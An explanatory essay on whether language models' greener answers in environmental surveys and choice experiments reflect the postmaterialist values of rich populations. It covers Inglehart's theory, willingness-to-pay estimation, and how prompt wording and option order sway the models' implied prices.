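# Do AI Models' Pro-Nature Values Reflect the Postmaterialist Values of Rich Populations?

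## The question and how values are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often express more concern for nature than the people who answered the same questions about forests, fish stocks or the climate. One possible explanation is that the models learned postmaterialist values, and a concern for nature along with them, from the human writing they were trained on. Much of that writing comes from rich countries, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economically secure populations tend to develop postmaterialist values, meaning that they prioritize self-expression, participation and quality of life over economic and physical security.

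Suppose a fisheries office on a poor stretch of coast asks a model what to do about a shrinking catch, and the model recommends closing half the bay for five years. The families who fish there wanted a much milder limit, and someone objects that the model has rich people's values. Jaung gives a similar example in *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, where an instruction to stop fishing so that an ecosystem can recover may be good ecology but a disaster for a household that lives off the catch. Jaung found that three models put a higher price on nature than people did, and suggests that the models may have absorbed attitudes common in wealthier societies.

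Call this the inheritance explanation. It bundles together three claims that can fail separately:

1. Models are greener than people.
2. Rich populations are greener than poor ones, and postmaterialist values are the reason.
3. Models got their greenness from those populations.

The advice to close the bay does not show that the model is greener than the families. They may care about the bay just as much but know that they will bear the losses from closing it, or they may doubt the model's estimate of how fast the fish will return. Even if the model is greener, that would not link its values to wealth, since poor populations may be as concerned about nature as rich ones. And if rich populations are greener for Inglehart's reason, the model might still have got its answers elsewhere, for instance from its developer's written instructions. To show that the model inherited its values from rich,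 postmaterialist populations, researchers would need to find that its answers are closer to theirs than to anyone else's, preferably on questions unrelated to nature as well.

### Why rich populations might be greener

Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, argued that people who grow up taking survival for granted come to value autonomy and quality of life above economic and physical security, and largely keep those priorities as adults. Environmental protection is one of the aims that become more important with this shift, so the postmaterialism thesis predicts that generations that grew up secure will care more about nature.

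The prosperity hypothesis comes from environmental economics and does not require people's basic values to change. As their incomes rise, people want a cleaner environment, much as they want more of other goods, and richer households can more easily give up some consumption for it.

The sociologist Riley Dunlap and colleagues argued that environmental concern has spread across the world, to poor countries as well as rich ones and to ordinary citizens as well as elites. According to this globalization thesis, national wealth does not explain who is concerned.

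Franzen and Meyer (2010) point out in *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective* that the postmaterialism thesis and the prosperity hypothesis can both be true, because values and income can each add to concern, whereas the globalization thesis contradicts both. Values and income are hard to tell apart in practice because they usually rise together, but Inglehart's theory separates them in some cases. He attributes postmaterialism to feeling secure during childhood, which depends on welfare institutions as well as average income, so he would not expect especially high levels of it in Kuwait. The difference matters for the inheritance explanation. If rich people are greener only because they can afford to be, the objector at the fisheries meeting has attributed to their values what is due to their income. A model has no income, but it could have picked up the opinions that comfortable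 people write down without sharing the circumstances that made those opinions easy to hold.

### How researchers measure concern in people

*The development of global environmental concern during the last three decades* (Franzen and Bahr, 2024) defines environmental concern as having three parts: the belief that human activity endangers nature, worry about it, and willingness to do something about it. A farmer may know how dirty the river is and worry about it, yet still refuse a higher tax to clean it. Franzen and Bahr ran a factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, on nine standard survey items. Willingness to bear costs formed one cluster, and belief and worry together formed another.

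Seriousness ratings are the least demanding measure, because respondents give up nothing by rating a threat as dangerous. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) runs a common questionnaire in many countries. In its 2020 environment module (ISSP, 2019), people rate river pollution, farm pesticides, climate change and other threats on a scale from extremely dangerous to not dangerous at all. A high rating may come from local experience, since someone who lives beside a filthy river has reason to call it dangerous whatever their values. Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Do Global Attitudes and Behaviors Support Sustainable Development?*, Leiserowitz, Kates and Parris (2005) describe a 34-country survey in which large majorities gave the strongest possible response for seven of eight environmental problems.

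Forced-choice questions make respondents give something up, though only hypothetically. The World Values Survey question, quoted in QoG's *Protecting environment vs economic growth (%)*, asks whether to prioritize the environment, even if growth slows and some jobs are lost, or growth and jobs, even if the environment suffers to some extent. Leiserowitz and colleagues object that this sets up an either/or dilemma. The question has no option for respondents who believe that protecting nature can create jobs.

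Inglehart defends forced choices for measuring postmaterialism. Almost everyone likes economic security, physical security and freedom of speech, so people asked to rate such goals tend to rate them all highly, and differences appear only when they must rank them. The short version in the ISSP questionnaire offers four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting freedom of speech. Respondents name their first and second priorities, and their score is how many of those two are postmaterialist goals, which are more say in government and freedom of speech. None of the four goals mentions nature, so the measure does not build in a link between postmaterialism and environmental concern, and a researcher can test a model for each separately.

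Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up for a stated improvement. Opinion surveys usually measure it loosely. ISSP, for instance, asks how willing people are to pay "much higher prices" or "much higher taxes", without naming a sum. Answers also depend a good deal on what people would be paying for. In a 2002 survey that Leiserowitz and colleagues report, 44 percent of people in high-income countries and 41 percent in low-income countries were very willing to pay a tenth more for an environmentally friendly car. When the question was about petrol, with the extra money going to reduce air pollution, the figures were 28 percent in high-income countries and 36 percent in low-income ones.

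Economists who want an actual sum often infer it from choices. In a choice experiment, people pick repeatedly between options that differ in their features and their price, and the researcher fits a model of those picks, commonly a multinomial logit. Each option *j* gets a score *V*ⱼ, a weighted sum of its features and its cost, and the probability of choosing it is exp(*V*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*V*) over all the options on offer. The researcher estimates the weights that best fit the observed choices. The willingness to pay for a feature is then

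WTP = −(weight on the feature) / (weight on cost).

If an extra hectare of protected mangrove raises an option's score by 0.6 and each extra euro lowers it by 0.02, the hectare has an implied value of 30 euros, which nobody had to state directly.

### How researchers put the same questions to a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, so researchers have to decide what to count as its answer.

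One method is to ask a model the same question many times and tally its answers. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of views on environmental, social and governance issues in investing, collected 100 independent answers per model to a question about concern over climate change. Every model, including GPT-5, gave a "high concern" answer every time, while 49 percent of the human respondents in the comparison survey did. Each model's answers therefore showed more concern and less variation than the human respondents' answers.

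Another method is to read the model's probabilities directly. Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, made each model reply with a single letter and extracted its raw scores, called logits, for each option's letter. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. For option *i* with score *z*ᵢ, the probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the options. Researchers can then compare these probabilities with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each option. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) had earlier made the same kind of comparison, scoring similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from zero for identical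 distributions to one for distributions with no overlap. If a model puts 90, 10 and 0 percent on three options and a country's people split 40, 35 and 25, the distance is about 0.5, even though both favour the same option.

Some researchers record only a model's most likely answer, which is quick and repeatable, but the choice of method can decide the result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 World Values Survey prompts and measured the average squared difference between their answers and people's, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its replies repeatedly, its distance from American respondents was 0.022, about the size of the gap between two Western countries. With only the most likely reply, the distance was 0.188, more than twice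 the gap of 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

Libovický also measured how answers correlate. People who worry about social justice often worry about the environment too, and such links form a pattern across a whole questionnaire. The Mistral setup whose average answers were closest to Americans' had a pattern much further from theirs (1.62 on Libovický's measure) than any two of the human populations were from each other (0.64 to 0.95). This matters for whether models inherit postmaterialist values, because the postmaterialism thesis is about priorities that people tend to hold together. A model could match the average German on every item without its answers correlating as Germans' answers do.

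Choice experiments can also be run on models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gives models the role of travel assistant, presents them with repeated choice dilemmas, and compares their implied willingness to pay with human figures from the economics literature. Asking a model directly for a sum seems less reliable. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's proposed spending on ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions.

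All of these methods measure a model's output under particular conditions, which does not establish that the model holds a value. Kunkel and colleagues dropped three models because their answers depended on the order of the options. The remaining models gave greener answers in the role of an environmental campaigner and usually less green ones in the role of an economic liberal. Human answers also shift with wording, but a person who agrees to a higher fuel tax may have to pay it, while a model never will. A model can also reproduce opinions that differ from its default answers. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked models to predict how willing people in 125 countries think others are to contribute money to climate action, and the best predictions missed by about five percentage points on average.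 *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* warns that surveys written for people have limited validity for models.

This may not matter much to the fisheries office, which receives a model's outputs and does not need a theory of what produces them. A harder problem for the office is that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its open-ended advice, a criticism Libovický also notes.

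### Where a skew could enter, and who the comparison is with

A value skew is a consistent difference between the values a model expresses and those of a stated human population. It could arise at either of two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and in doing so learns which opinions usually follow which questions. Locatelli and colleagues cite warnings that this text comes predominantly from Western and high-income countries, whose populations psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). If people in those countries write about nature with unusual concern, a model trained on their writing could reproduce that concern without anyone intending it.

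In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with example answers, feedback from people who compare its replies, and written principles. Raters who prefer the greener of two replies will push the model towards greener answers, and a principle about avoiding harm might do the same. Kunkel and colleagues found that versions of an open-source model called Sauerkraut, fine-tuned from a shared Llama base, differed noticeably from one another, and they take this as a sign that post-training choices alone can change a model's environmental answers. Text and ratings from rich populations could pass those populations' values on to the model, but a rule written by a company's staff may reflect only the company's policy.

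Calling a model "greener" also requires specifying a reference population, the group of people whose values the model is measured against or aligned to. Kunkel and colleagues used the German public, while Locatelli and colleagues compared models with 72 countries. The same model could be greener than one of these populations and no greener than another. In the bay, the reference population might be the fishing families, the whole nation, or everyone with an interest in the survival of the fish, including people not yet born. Comparing a model with one of these groups only describes the model, but aligning it to that group means deciding whose wishes its advice should follow, which can't be settled with survey data.

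## A choice experiment on nature in 21 countries

Wanggi Jaung of Chungnam National University in South Korea studies non-market valuation, or how much things are worth to people when nobody buys or sells them. For the study in *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, Jaung collected existing choice experiments from 21 countries, in which people had shown what they would pay for forests, clean air, wildlife habitat or less waste. Jaung then gave the same scenarios to three open-source models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and estimated the prices their choices implied.

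*Technological Forecasting & Social Change* has accepted the full paper, *Does AI value the environment?* Jaung's summary gives the direction of each result but no figures or model sizes.

The models put higher prices on nature than people did, across countries and kinds of improvement. Their prices were especially high for benefits that do not depend on anyone using the forest or river. The three models also differed from one another, and Jaung concludes that there is no single AI value system. The gap between models and people was largest in Western countries. Jaung thinks this fits the idea that models learned nature-centred ("ecocentric") views from text written in wealthier societies.

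If the higher prices are reliable, they support the claim that models value nature more than people do. The Western pattern is the main evidence about where that difference came from, but it is hard to interpret.

### How choices become prices

Suppose economists want to know what the residents of a coastal town would pay to restore the seagrass in their bay. A choice experiment would go roughly like this:

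1. The economists describe the project by a few attributes, such as hectares of seagrass restored, number of nesting seabirds and yearly cost to each household, and pick several levels for each.
2. They combine these levels into options and put two or three options on each choice card, usually with an extra one in which nothing changes and nobody pays.
3. Each resident works through a series of cards and picks one option from each.
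4. The economists fit a multinomial logit to the picks and compute WTP = −(attribute coefficient) / (cost coefficient), a coefficient being the weight on an attribute.

The result is the payment that would offset the benefit of an improvement. Suppose the coefficients are 0.05 per hectare and −0.04 per euro. A hectare is then worth 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25 euros a year, and 30 hectares are worth 37.50 euros. If a card offers 30 hectares for 25 euros, the offer scores 30 × 0.05 − 25 × 0.04 = 0.5, compared with 0 for no change. The logit formula then predicts that 62 percent of residents will choose it. If the cost rises to 37.50 euros, the score drops to 0 and the predicted split is even.

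A hypothetical language model whose choices fit the same 0.05 per hectare but only −0.01 per euro would pick the 25-euro project 78 percent of the time, which is not very different from the residents' 62 percent. But its implied price would be 5 euros a hectare, four times the residents' price, because it responds less to cost while giving seagrass the same weight.

A high WTP can therefore mean that a model gives nature a lot of weight, or that it gives money very little. Researchers can partly separate these if the cards also include a benefit unrelated to nature, such as a shorter drive to the beach. If a model only gives money too little weight, its WTP for the shorter drive will be inflated by the same factor as its WTP for nature.

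There is a good reason to expect some neglect of cost, which is that a model has no budget. Income limits what the residents can offer, and a resident who picks the 25-euro project can at least imagine what else the money would have bought. Unless the prompt states an income, a model has nothing to compare the price with. (Surveys of people have a milder version of this problem, since people often state higher amounts than they pay when the money is real. The human benchmark may therefore be too high already, and the models still exceed it.)

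### Do models overpay for other things too?

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* offers a useful comparison, because its choices have little to do with nature. Its researchers generated all 480 combinations of seven hotel-room attributes, including price, and paired them at random into 240 dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose on behalf of a user about whom they knew nothing. The human figures come from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of what guests would pay at a Hong Kong hotel. These are the implied prices in Hong Kong dollars:

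| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

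Only ten of the eighteen model prices are above the human price, so neglect of cost cannot fully explain the results. All three models valued the harbour view less than people did. That view is the closest thing on the list to an environmental good, though it is very different from a protected habitat. Still, Llama's price for a refundable booking was 13 times the human one. If models can overprice hotel bookings by that much, a high price for a wetland may be weak evidence of how they treat wetlands in particular.

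The wording of the options accounts for part of the excess. Llama's price for the hotel club fell from 1,874 to 864 dollars when the researchers cut the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When they added a passage about beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view, Gemini's average price almost doubled, and those of GPT-4o and Llama more than quadrupled. This is a worry for studies of nature, because a survey about an obscure wetland usually has to explain what the wetland is and why it matters, while the cost needs only a number. People read the same explanation, but it may affect them less.

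The order of the options also mattered. Swapping them raised GPT-4o's price for the view from 116 to 365 dollars and lowered Llama's from 511 to 193, while Gemini's barely changed. Four smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, did much worse. The attributes explained their choices poorly, the models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, and in some cases they appeared to prefer higher prices. The researchers left these models out of the main results.

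Jaung's study includes Llama 3.1, though the model comes in several sizes and the larger ones may be less affected by option order. If a model mostly picks the first option, the attribute and cost coefficients can both end up close to zero, and dividing one by the other can give almost any price. A model that favours early options will also seem to favour conservation if the cards list the conservation projects first and "no change" last.

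A steady bias, such as neglect of cost or a preference for early options, could explain Jaung's main result, that the models' prices were higher across countries and attributes. Random noise alone would not explain it, because noise should push prices down as well as up.

The age of the models also matters, because Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and models have improved a lot since. In the hotel study, the 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closest to the human price for the club, the booking, the smartphone and the minibar, and its results changed least when the prompts were reworded. That suggests newer models might also show a smaller gap on nature, although we can't safely infer this from hotel rooms. Gemini's prices also depended heavily on who was paying. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company covered everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as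 possible, its price for the club rose from $849 to $92,562. When it described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. A conservation scenario that leaves the payer's finances vague could therefore produce very different prices from one that describes a household.

Investment is closer to Jaung's subject. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* gave models questions from existing surveys of professional and retail investors, and found the models more willing than the investors to give up financial returns for better environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. This fits a green skew, but ESG also covers issues such as labour practices and company boards, so the result is not specific to nature. The models also expected larger extra returns from companies with high ESG scores than the investors did. Someone who expects to profit from a green investment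 sacrifices less by choosing it, although the study describes the models' preferences as driven by values.

The models in that study largely agreed with one another, whereas Jaung's three did not. Both results can be true if models tend to lean the same way but by different amounts. Those differences still complicate the inheritance explanation. Gemma, Llama and Mistral all come from Western companies and presumably learned from much of the same web text. Shared text could explain why all three lean green, but the differences in degree must have another cause, such as post-training, a different mix of data or instability in the estimates.

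Jaung recommends keeping a variety of models in use so that no single outlook dominates environmental decisions. That would help only if the differences between models are stable. GPT-4o's price for the harbour view tripled when two options were swapped. If a model's price for a forest changes that much for the same reason, using several models mostly adds noise.

### Valuing nature that nobody uses

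Economists distinguish use values from non-use values. A mangrove forest has use value for people who fish in it, cut its wood or rely on it for protection from storms. Non-use value is what the forest is worth to people whether or not they ever use it. For example, someone in Oslo who will never visit the mangrove might still pay to keep it. Non-use value includes existence value, which people place on the forest simply being there, and bequest value, which they place on leaving it to later generations.

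Economists can estimate many use values from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a lake. They can't do this for existence value, because the person in Oslo never travels anywhere or buys anything. They have to ask people instead, and choice experiments are one of the main ways to do it.

Jaung reports that the models put especially high value on this kind of benefit, which people often underweight in everyday decisions. This fits the idea that models learned ecocentric attitudes, since a lot of conservation writing argues that species and wild places matter for their own sake. It also fits the postmaterialism thesis reasonably well, because protecting a forest that people will never see does nothing for their own economic or physical security.

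But a model might show the same pattern whatever its training text said about nature. It does not fish, drink from the river or live behind the mangrove, so it has no use for any of the goods on the cards. Unless the prompt gives it the role of someone who does, it is in the same position as the person in Oslo for every site. A study could check this by comparing the model with people who live far from each site and never use it, in poor countries as well as rich ones. If the model's pattern of prices matched theirs everywhere, that would suggest the pattern comes from not using the site rather than from the values of rich populations.

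High non-use values also need to be tested for scope, which means checking whether people offer more money to protect a larger amount. The sum need not rise in proportion, but someone who offers the same for a thousand hectares as for a hundred thousand may be expressing approval of conservation in general, without valuing either area. Choice experiments can test this by varying the area from card to card. In eleven questions, Kunkel and colleagues asked models directly for sums to cut emissions or conserve freshwater and ecosystems. Those questions are less suited to a scope test because the answers depended so heavily on the unit.

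### Would inherited values make the gap largest in the West?

Jaung points out that online discussion of the environment is often strongest in Western countries, where people can also more easily afford green choices. This could explain why the Western results stand out if models learned their values from that discussion, but the simplest version of the explanation predicts the opposite. A model that had adopted the values of people in rich countries and applied them everywhere should agree with those people and disagree with everyone else.

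The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose that people would pay 40 euros for some improvement in a rich country and 10 euros for the same improvement in a poor one, and consider four models that follow different rules:

| Model's rule | Rich country (people pay 40) | Poor country (people pay 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 40 | 40: no gap | 40: gap of 30, or 4 times the human price |
| Always answers 50 | 50: gap of 10, or 1.25 times | 50: gap of 40, or 5 times |
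| Doubles the local price | 80: gap of 40, or 2 times | 20: gap of 10, or 2 times |
| Exaggerates more in the rich country | 120: gap of 80, or 3 times | 15: gap of 5, or 1.5 times |

The model that always answers 40 is the clearest case of inheriting rich people's values, and its gap is entirely in the poor country. The model that always answers 50 gives a greener answer than people in either country, and its gap is also larger in the poor country. The doubling model has a larger gap in the rich country when measured in euros, but it has no special connection to rich people's values because it exaggerates everyone's by the same factor.

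The interpretation of Jaung's study therefore depends heavily on whether the Western gap is absolute (a difference in money) or relative (a ratio), which is unclear from the summary. If it is absolute, a model that multiplied every country's price by the same number could produce it. A larger relative gap in the West would rule that out and be better evidence for Jaung's reading. It could arise if the people who write about Western forests value nature more than their neighbours do, so that a model given a Western scenario overestimates what ordinary Westerners would pay. Even then, the model would have inherited the values of campaigners, scientists and others who write a lot about nature, rather than those of the rich population as a whole, who would still pay only 40.

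With prices for all 21 countries, it would be fairly easy to tell these cases apart. One could fit a line to the logarithms of the prices:

ln(model's price) = *a* + *b* × ln(people's price)

A slope *b* of 0 means the model gives the same price everywhere, and a slope of 1 means it multiplies the local price by a constant. If the slope is above 1, the multiplier is larger where the local price is higher. The model in the table that answers 120 and 15 has a slope of 1.5.

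A constant multiple could also come from the design of the human surveys, without the model knowing anything about local values. Researchers normally choose the prices on their cards to suit local incomes. Suppose a model judges each cost by where it falls in the range on the cards, so that an option's score is

*V* = *a* × (improvement) − *b* × (cost / *P*)

where *P* is the highest price shown, and *a* and *b* are now the model's weights on the improvement and on relative cost. The cost coefficient is −*b*/*P*, so the WTP for one unit of improvement is *aP*/*b*, which rises in proportion to *P*. If *a*/*b* is 0.8, and the cards go up to 100 euros in the rich country and 25 in the poor one, the model's implied prices are 80 and 20. Those are exactly the doubling model's answers.

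The hotel study contains a partial test of this. When its researchers restated the room prices in US dollars, which made every number about eight times smaller, the implied values were mostly similar once converted back into Hong Kong dollars. The models' choices evidently didn't depend on the particular numbers. The models may have judged each price against the others on offer or taken the exchange rate into account, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

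Another test would vary a person's stated income while keeping the prices fixed. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) used this kind of design to study how much GPT-4o would pay for a shorter journey. It tested every combination of its factors, including the traveller's income and the purpose of the trip. The same approach to forests would show whether the amount a model would pay for nature depends on the person's income or mainly on the prices shown.

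### Comparing countries that answered different surveys

People and models faced the same choices within each of Jaung's scenarios, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Comparing the gap between people and models across countries is riskier, because the human figures come from separate studies. Such studies can differ in the good they offer, whether people pay through a tax or a donation, and whether they pay once or every year. If the Western studies happened to be mostly about wildlife and the others mostly about waste, a difference between goods would look like a difference between countries.

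The dates of the studies can also affect the comparison. People surveyed fifteen years ago answered with the attitudes and prices of that time in mind, while a model has learned from text written since. The model's higher price could partly reflect inflation or a general rise in concern. Adjusting for inflation is straightforward, and it made little difference to the findings in the hotel study. Adjusting for a change in attitudes would require a newer survey.

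Blackman, Jeuland and Leguizamo (2026), in *Willingness to pay for climate mitigation*, avoided most of these problems by giving one survey to representative samples in the United States and six of Latin America's leading emitters. They used contingent valuation, which asks what people would pay for a whole package instead of inferring prices from choices between many options. The package was net zero emissions worldwide by 2050. They also varied the survey across parts of the sample to test whether the amount people would pay depended on how the costs of decarbonization were distributed.

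Giving the same survey to models would allow a much cleaner comparison between a rich country and several poorer ones, because the human answers would all concern the same good and come from the same year. It would also show whether the models' prices depend on who bears the cost. Jaung considers this the central question when strict conservation burdens small-scale fishers and farmers most.

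## Inglehart's study of 43 societies

Jaung suggests that models absorbed nature-centred attitudes from wealthier societies, which assumes that wealthier societies have those attitudes. In *Public Support for Environmental Protection*, Inglehart (1995) looked for them in surveys from 43 rich and poor countries. People with postmaterialist values were more supportive of protecting the environment. But support was also strong in some poor countries, which the theory had not predicted, so Inglehart added a second explanation. Researchers still disagree about whether this improved the theory or made it impossible to refute.

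### How security changes values

The theory combines two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to what they most urgently need and lack. Inglehart compares this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that each extra unit of a good adds less benefit than the one before. A family unsure of next month's food puts food first. Once food is certain, more of it adds little, so the family gives more weight to having a say at work or living somewhere pleasant. On this account, poor people also want freedom, but they have more urgent needs.

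By itself, the scarcity hypothesis implies that people's values should change with the economy. The socialization hypothesis adds that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them relatively little afterwards. Someone who went hungry as a child and became rich at forty should stay fairly materialist, while their children, who never went hungry, should be less so.

Together, these hypotheses imply that a country's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. Suppose materialists outnumber postmaterialists by 50 percentage points among the oldest fifth of adults, but postmaterialists lead by 10 points among the young people who eventually replace them. The national balance then moves 12 points towards postmaterialism (a fifth of 60) without anyone changing their mind. This change lags behind prosperity because the first children of a prosperous era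 take ten or fifteen years to reach voting age.

The evidence for this part of the theory is fairly strong. In surveys of six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were the larger group among those aged 18 to 25. To check whether people became more materialist as they aged, Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts through almost yearly surveys until 2000. No cohort was more materialist at the end than at the start. In the United States, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about 3 to 1 in the early 1970s, but by about 2000 postmaterialists outnumbered materialists by 2.5 to 1. Low-income societies that had seen little growth in five decades showed no such gap between generations on a broader measure of values, which would also be hard to explain if ageing caused the gap.

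Generational replacement can't fully explain the change, though, because most cohorts became somewhat less materialist over those thirty years. Inflation may be part of the reason, since fighting rising prices is one of the goals people choose from, and all the cohorts' scores dipped when inflation rose and recovered when it fell. Inglehart treats these dips as temporary, but they matter when comparing people with a model. A model may look much more postmaterialist than people surveyed during a burst of inflation, but similar to the same people surveyed a few years later.

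### Scoring the four goals

On the four-goal index, people whose top two priorities are order and stable prices count as materialists, those who pick more say in government and free speech count as postmaterialists, and everyone else is mixed. Inglehart scores a population by subtracting the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists. A country with 30 percent postmaterialists and 20 percent materialists scores +10.

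Four of the six possible pairs of goals are mixed, so someone who answered at random would be mixed two-thirds of the time and each pure type one-sixth of the time. A population of such people would score about zero, and so would one split evenly between committed materialists and committed postmaterialists. One way to tell the two populations apart is to check whether people's first choices predict their second. If the index measures a real priority, more than a third of the people who choose free speech first should choose more say in government second.

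Critics doubt that people's answers form a consistent pattern of this kind. *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) cites earlier research in which Americans' responses to the four goals were fundamentally random. Inglehart replies that factor analysis finds a clear materialist–postmaterialist dimension in almost every society where researchers have looked for it. Inglehart also cites Lafferty, a sceptic who surveyed Norwegians to test the idea and concluded, with Knutsen, that postmaterialism was central to Norwegians' view of the world. Researchers should check models' answers for the same consistency, since a model that tends to pick whichever goal is listed first could get almost any score.

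The index leaves out nature, so Inglehart had to show separately that postmaterialists care more about it. In *Environmentalism and Postmaterialism in China*, Citro (2013) explains that this is to be expected because environmental policy often slows growth but improves the quality of life. Postmaterialists should mind the slower growth less and value the better quality of life more.

### What the surveys found

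Inglehart wanted to know why some populations were willing to make financial sacrifices for the environment and others weren't. He used data from the 1990–93 World Values Survey, which covered 43 countries with 70 percent of the world's population. Most earlier research had been limited to rich democracies, but this survey also included authoritarian states and countries that had just left communism.

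The measure of support combined responses to four statements. The first two were that the respondent would give up part of their income, and that they would accept a tax rise, if the money went to preventing pollution. The other two were that the government should reduce pollution at no cost to the respondent, and that the problem is less urgent than people often suggest. Agreeing with the first two and disagreeing with the others counted as support. Three of the four statements are about money, so the measure reflects willingness to bear costs more than it reflects worry. That should raise scores in rich countries, where people can more easily afford to pay.

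According to Citro's summary, postmaterialists were more likely to favour protecting the environment, even if that meant less economic growth. The link held in both rich and developing countries but was much weaker in developing ones. Postmaterialists were also concentrated in rich countries. These findings fit the theory, but Franzen and Meyer point out that the data only partly supported its prediction about whole countries, because some of the countries with high support for environmental protection were developing nations.

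These results are compatible, because even a strong link between individuals' values and their concern may make little difference to national averages. Suppose that support for environmental protection is 20 points higher among postmaterialists than among everyone else. If postmaterialists make up 30 percent of one country and 5 percent of another, this makes average support only 5 points higher in the first country (25 percent of 20). A badly polluted river could easily have a larger effect on support.

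### Objective problems and subjective values

Inglehart explained the unexpected countries by arguing that people can come to support environmental protection in two ways. Many people in poor countries live with filthy air, unsafe water or exhausted soil. They don't need postmaterialist values to want these "objective problems" fixed, because their health and livelihoods are at stake. People in rich countries tend to have cleaner surroundings, and their support comes from "subjective values", meaning the change in priorities that the original theory describes.

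The survey answers partly fit this. According to Citro, people in rich countries tended to judge the global environment harshly and their own surroundings favourably, while people in heavily polluted countries did the reverse. Inglehart had too little data on actual environmental conditions to compare the two causes properly. The two causes seemed about equally strong overall, but rarely mattered in the same society at the same time.

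There are two ways to turn this account into a testable claim. Franzen and Meyer read it as two independent effects, which can be written as

concern = *a* + *b* × (postmaterialism) + *c* × (local pollution)

where *b* and *c* are both positive. *Postmaterialism and Environmental concern in international comparison* describes a stricter version, in which concern has different sources in developed and developing countries. Taken literally, that would make *b* close to zero in poor countries and *c* close to zero in rich ones. The two versions disagree about a postmaterialist who lives in a badly polluted city in a poor country. If the effects add up, that person should be among the most concerned people anywhere. On the stricter version, they should be about as concerned as their materialist neighbours.

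The additive version also shows why national averages say so little. In this invented example, *a* is 10, *b* is 50 and *c* is 40:

| | Postmaterialism (0 to 1) | Local pollution (0 to 1) | Concern about local problems | Concern about distant nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 0.6 | 0.25 | 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Poor country | 0.2 | 0.75 | 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

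The two populations are equally concerned about local problems, although values have a large effect in both. A survey that finds strong concern in poor countries therefore doesn't refute the account. The last column leaves out the pollution term, on the assumption that a dirty river at home doesn't make people care more about a coral reef on the other side of the world. In that column, concern is much higher in the rich country.

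### Could any result count against it?

To critics, the account seems able to fit any result. It can attribute environmental concern to values in a rich country and to pollution in a poor one, and it can explain a lack of concern by saying that the rich country is too clean to worry or that the poor one is too materialist. The criticism is stronger because Inglehart added pollution as a second path after seeing the results for the countries it was meant to explain.

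Defenders reply that researchers can measure values and pollution separately and check the effect of each. Brechin and Kempton had found environmentalism in both rich and poor countries and suggested that it was therefore not a product of postmaterialism. Kidd and Lee (1997), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Environment*, made the related point that Brechin and Kempton's data included no measure of postmaterialism, whereas the World Values Survey includes one.

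If the defenders are right, people in the more polluted districts of a poor country should be more concerned about the environment than people with similar incomes and values in its cleaner districts. Postmaterialists should be more concerned than materialists who have similar incomes and live with similar pollution. The extra concern in poor countries should be mostly about local problems. The critics would be right if concern were just as high in the cleaner districts, if values made no difference once income and pollution were held constant, or if people in poor countries worried as much about distant forests as people in rich countries do. The pollution also has to be visible, unlike carbon dioxide, because, as Franzen and Meyer note, people can only react to environmental conditions they can assess.

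Some evidence favors the defenders. Gelissen (2007), in *Explaining Popular Support for Environmental Protection*, found that differences in support across 50 nations were related to both average postmaterialism and GDP. Sarigöllü's 2009 comparison of Istanbul and Montreal, which Citro reviews, found more concern in Istanbul, the more polluted city. Within Istanbul, educated and wealthy people were more concerned, and they were also generally more postmaterialist. These results fit the additive version better than the strict one, although education or income, rather than values, might explain the difference within Istanbul.

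*International Public Opinion on the Environment* (1995) is more ambiguous. In two large surveys, people in developing countries rated their local and national environments lower than people in industrial countries did, as the pollution path requires. But both groups rated the global environment about the same, which sits awkwardly with the idea that rich populations are especially troubled by distant damage. (Rating the planet's condition is not quite the same as worrying about it, so this isn't decisive.)

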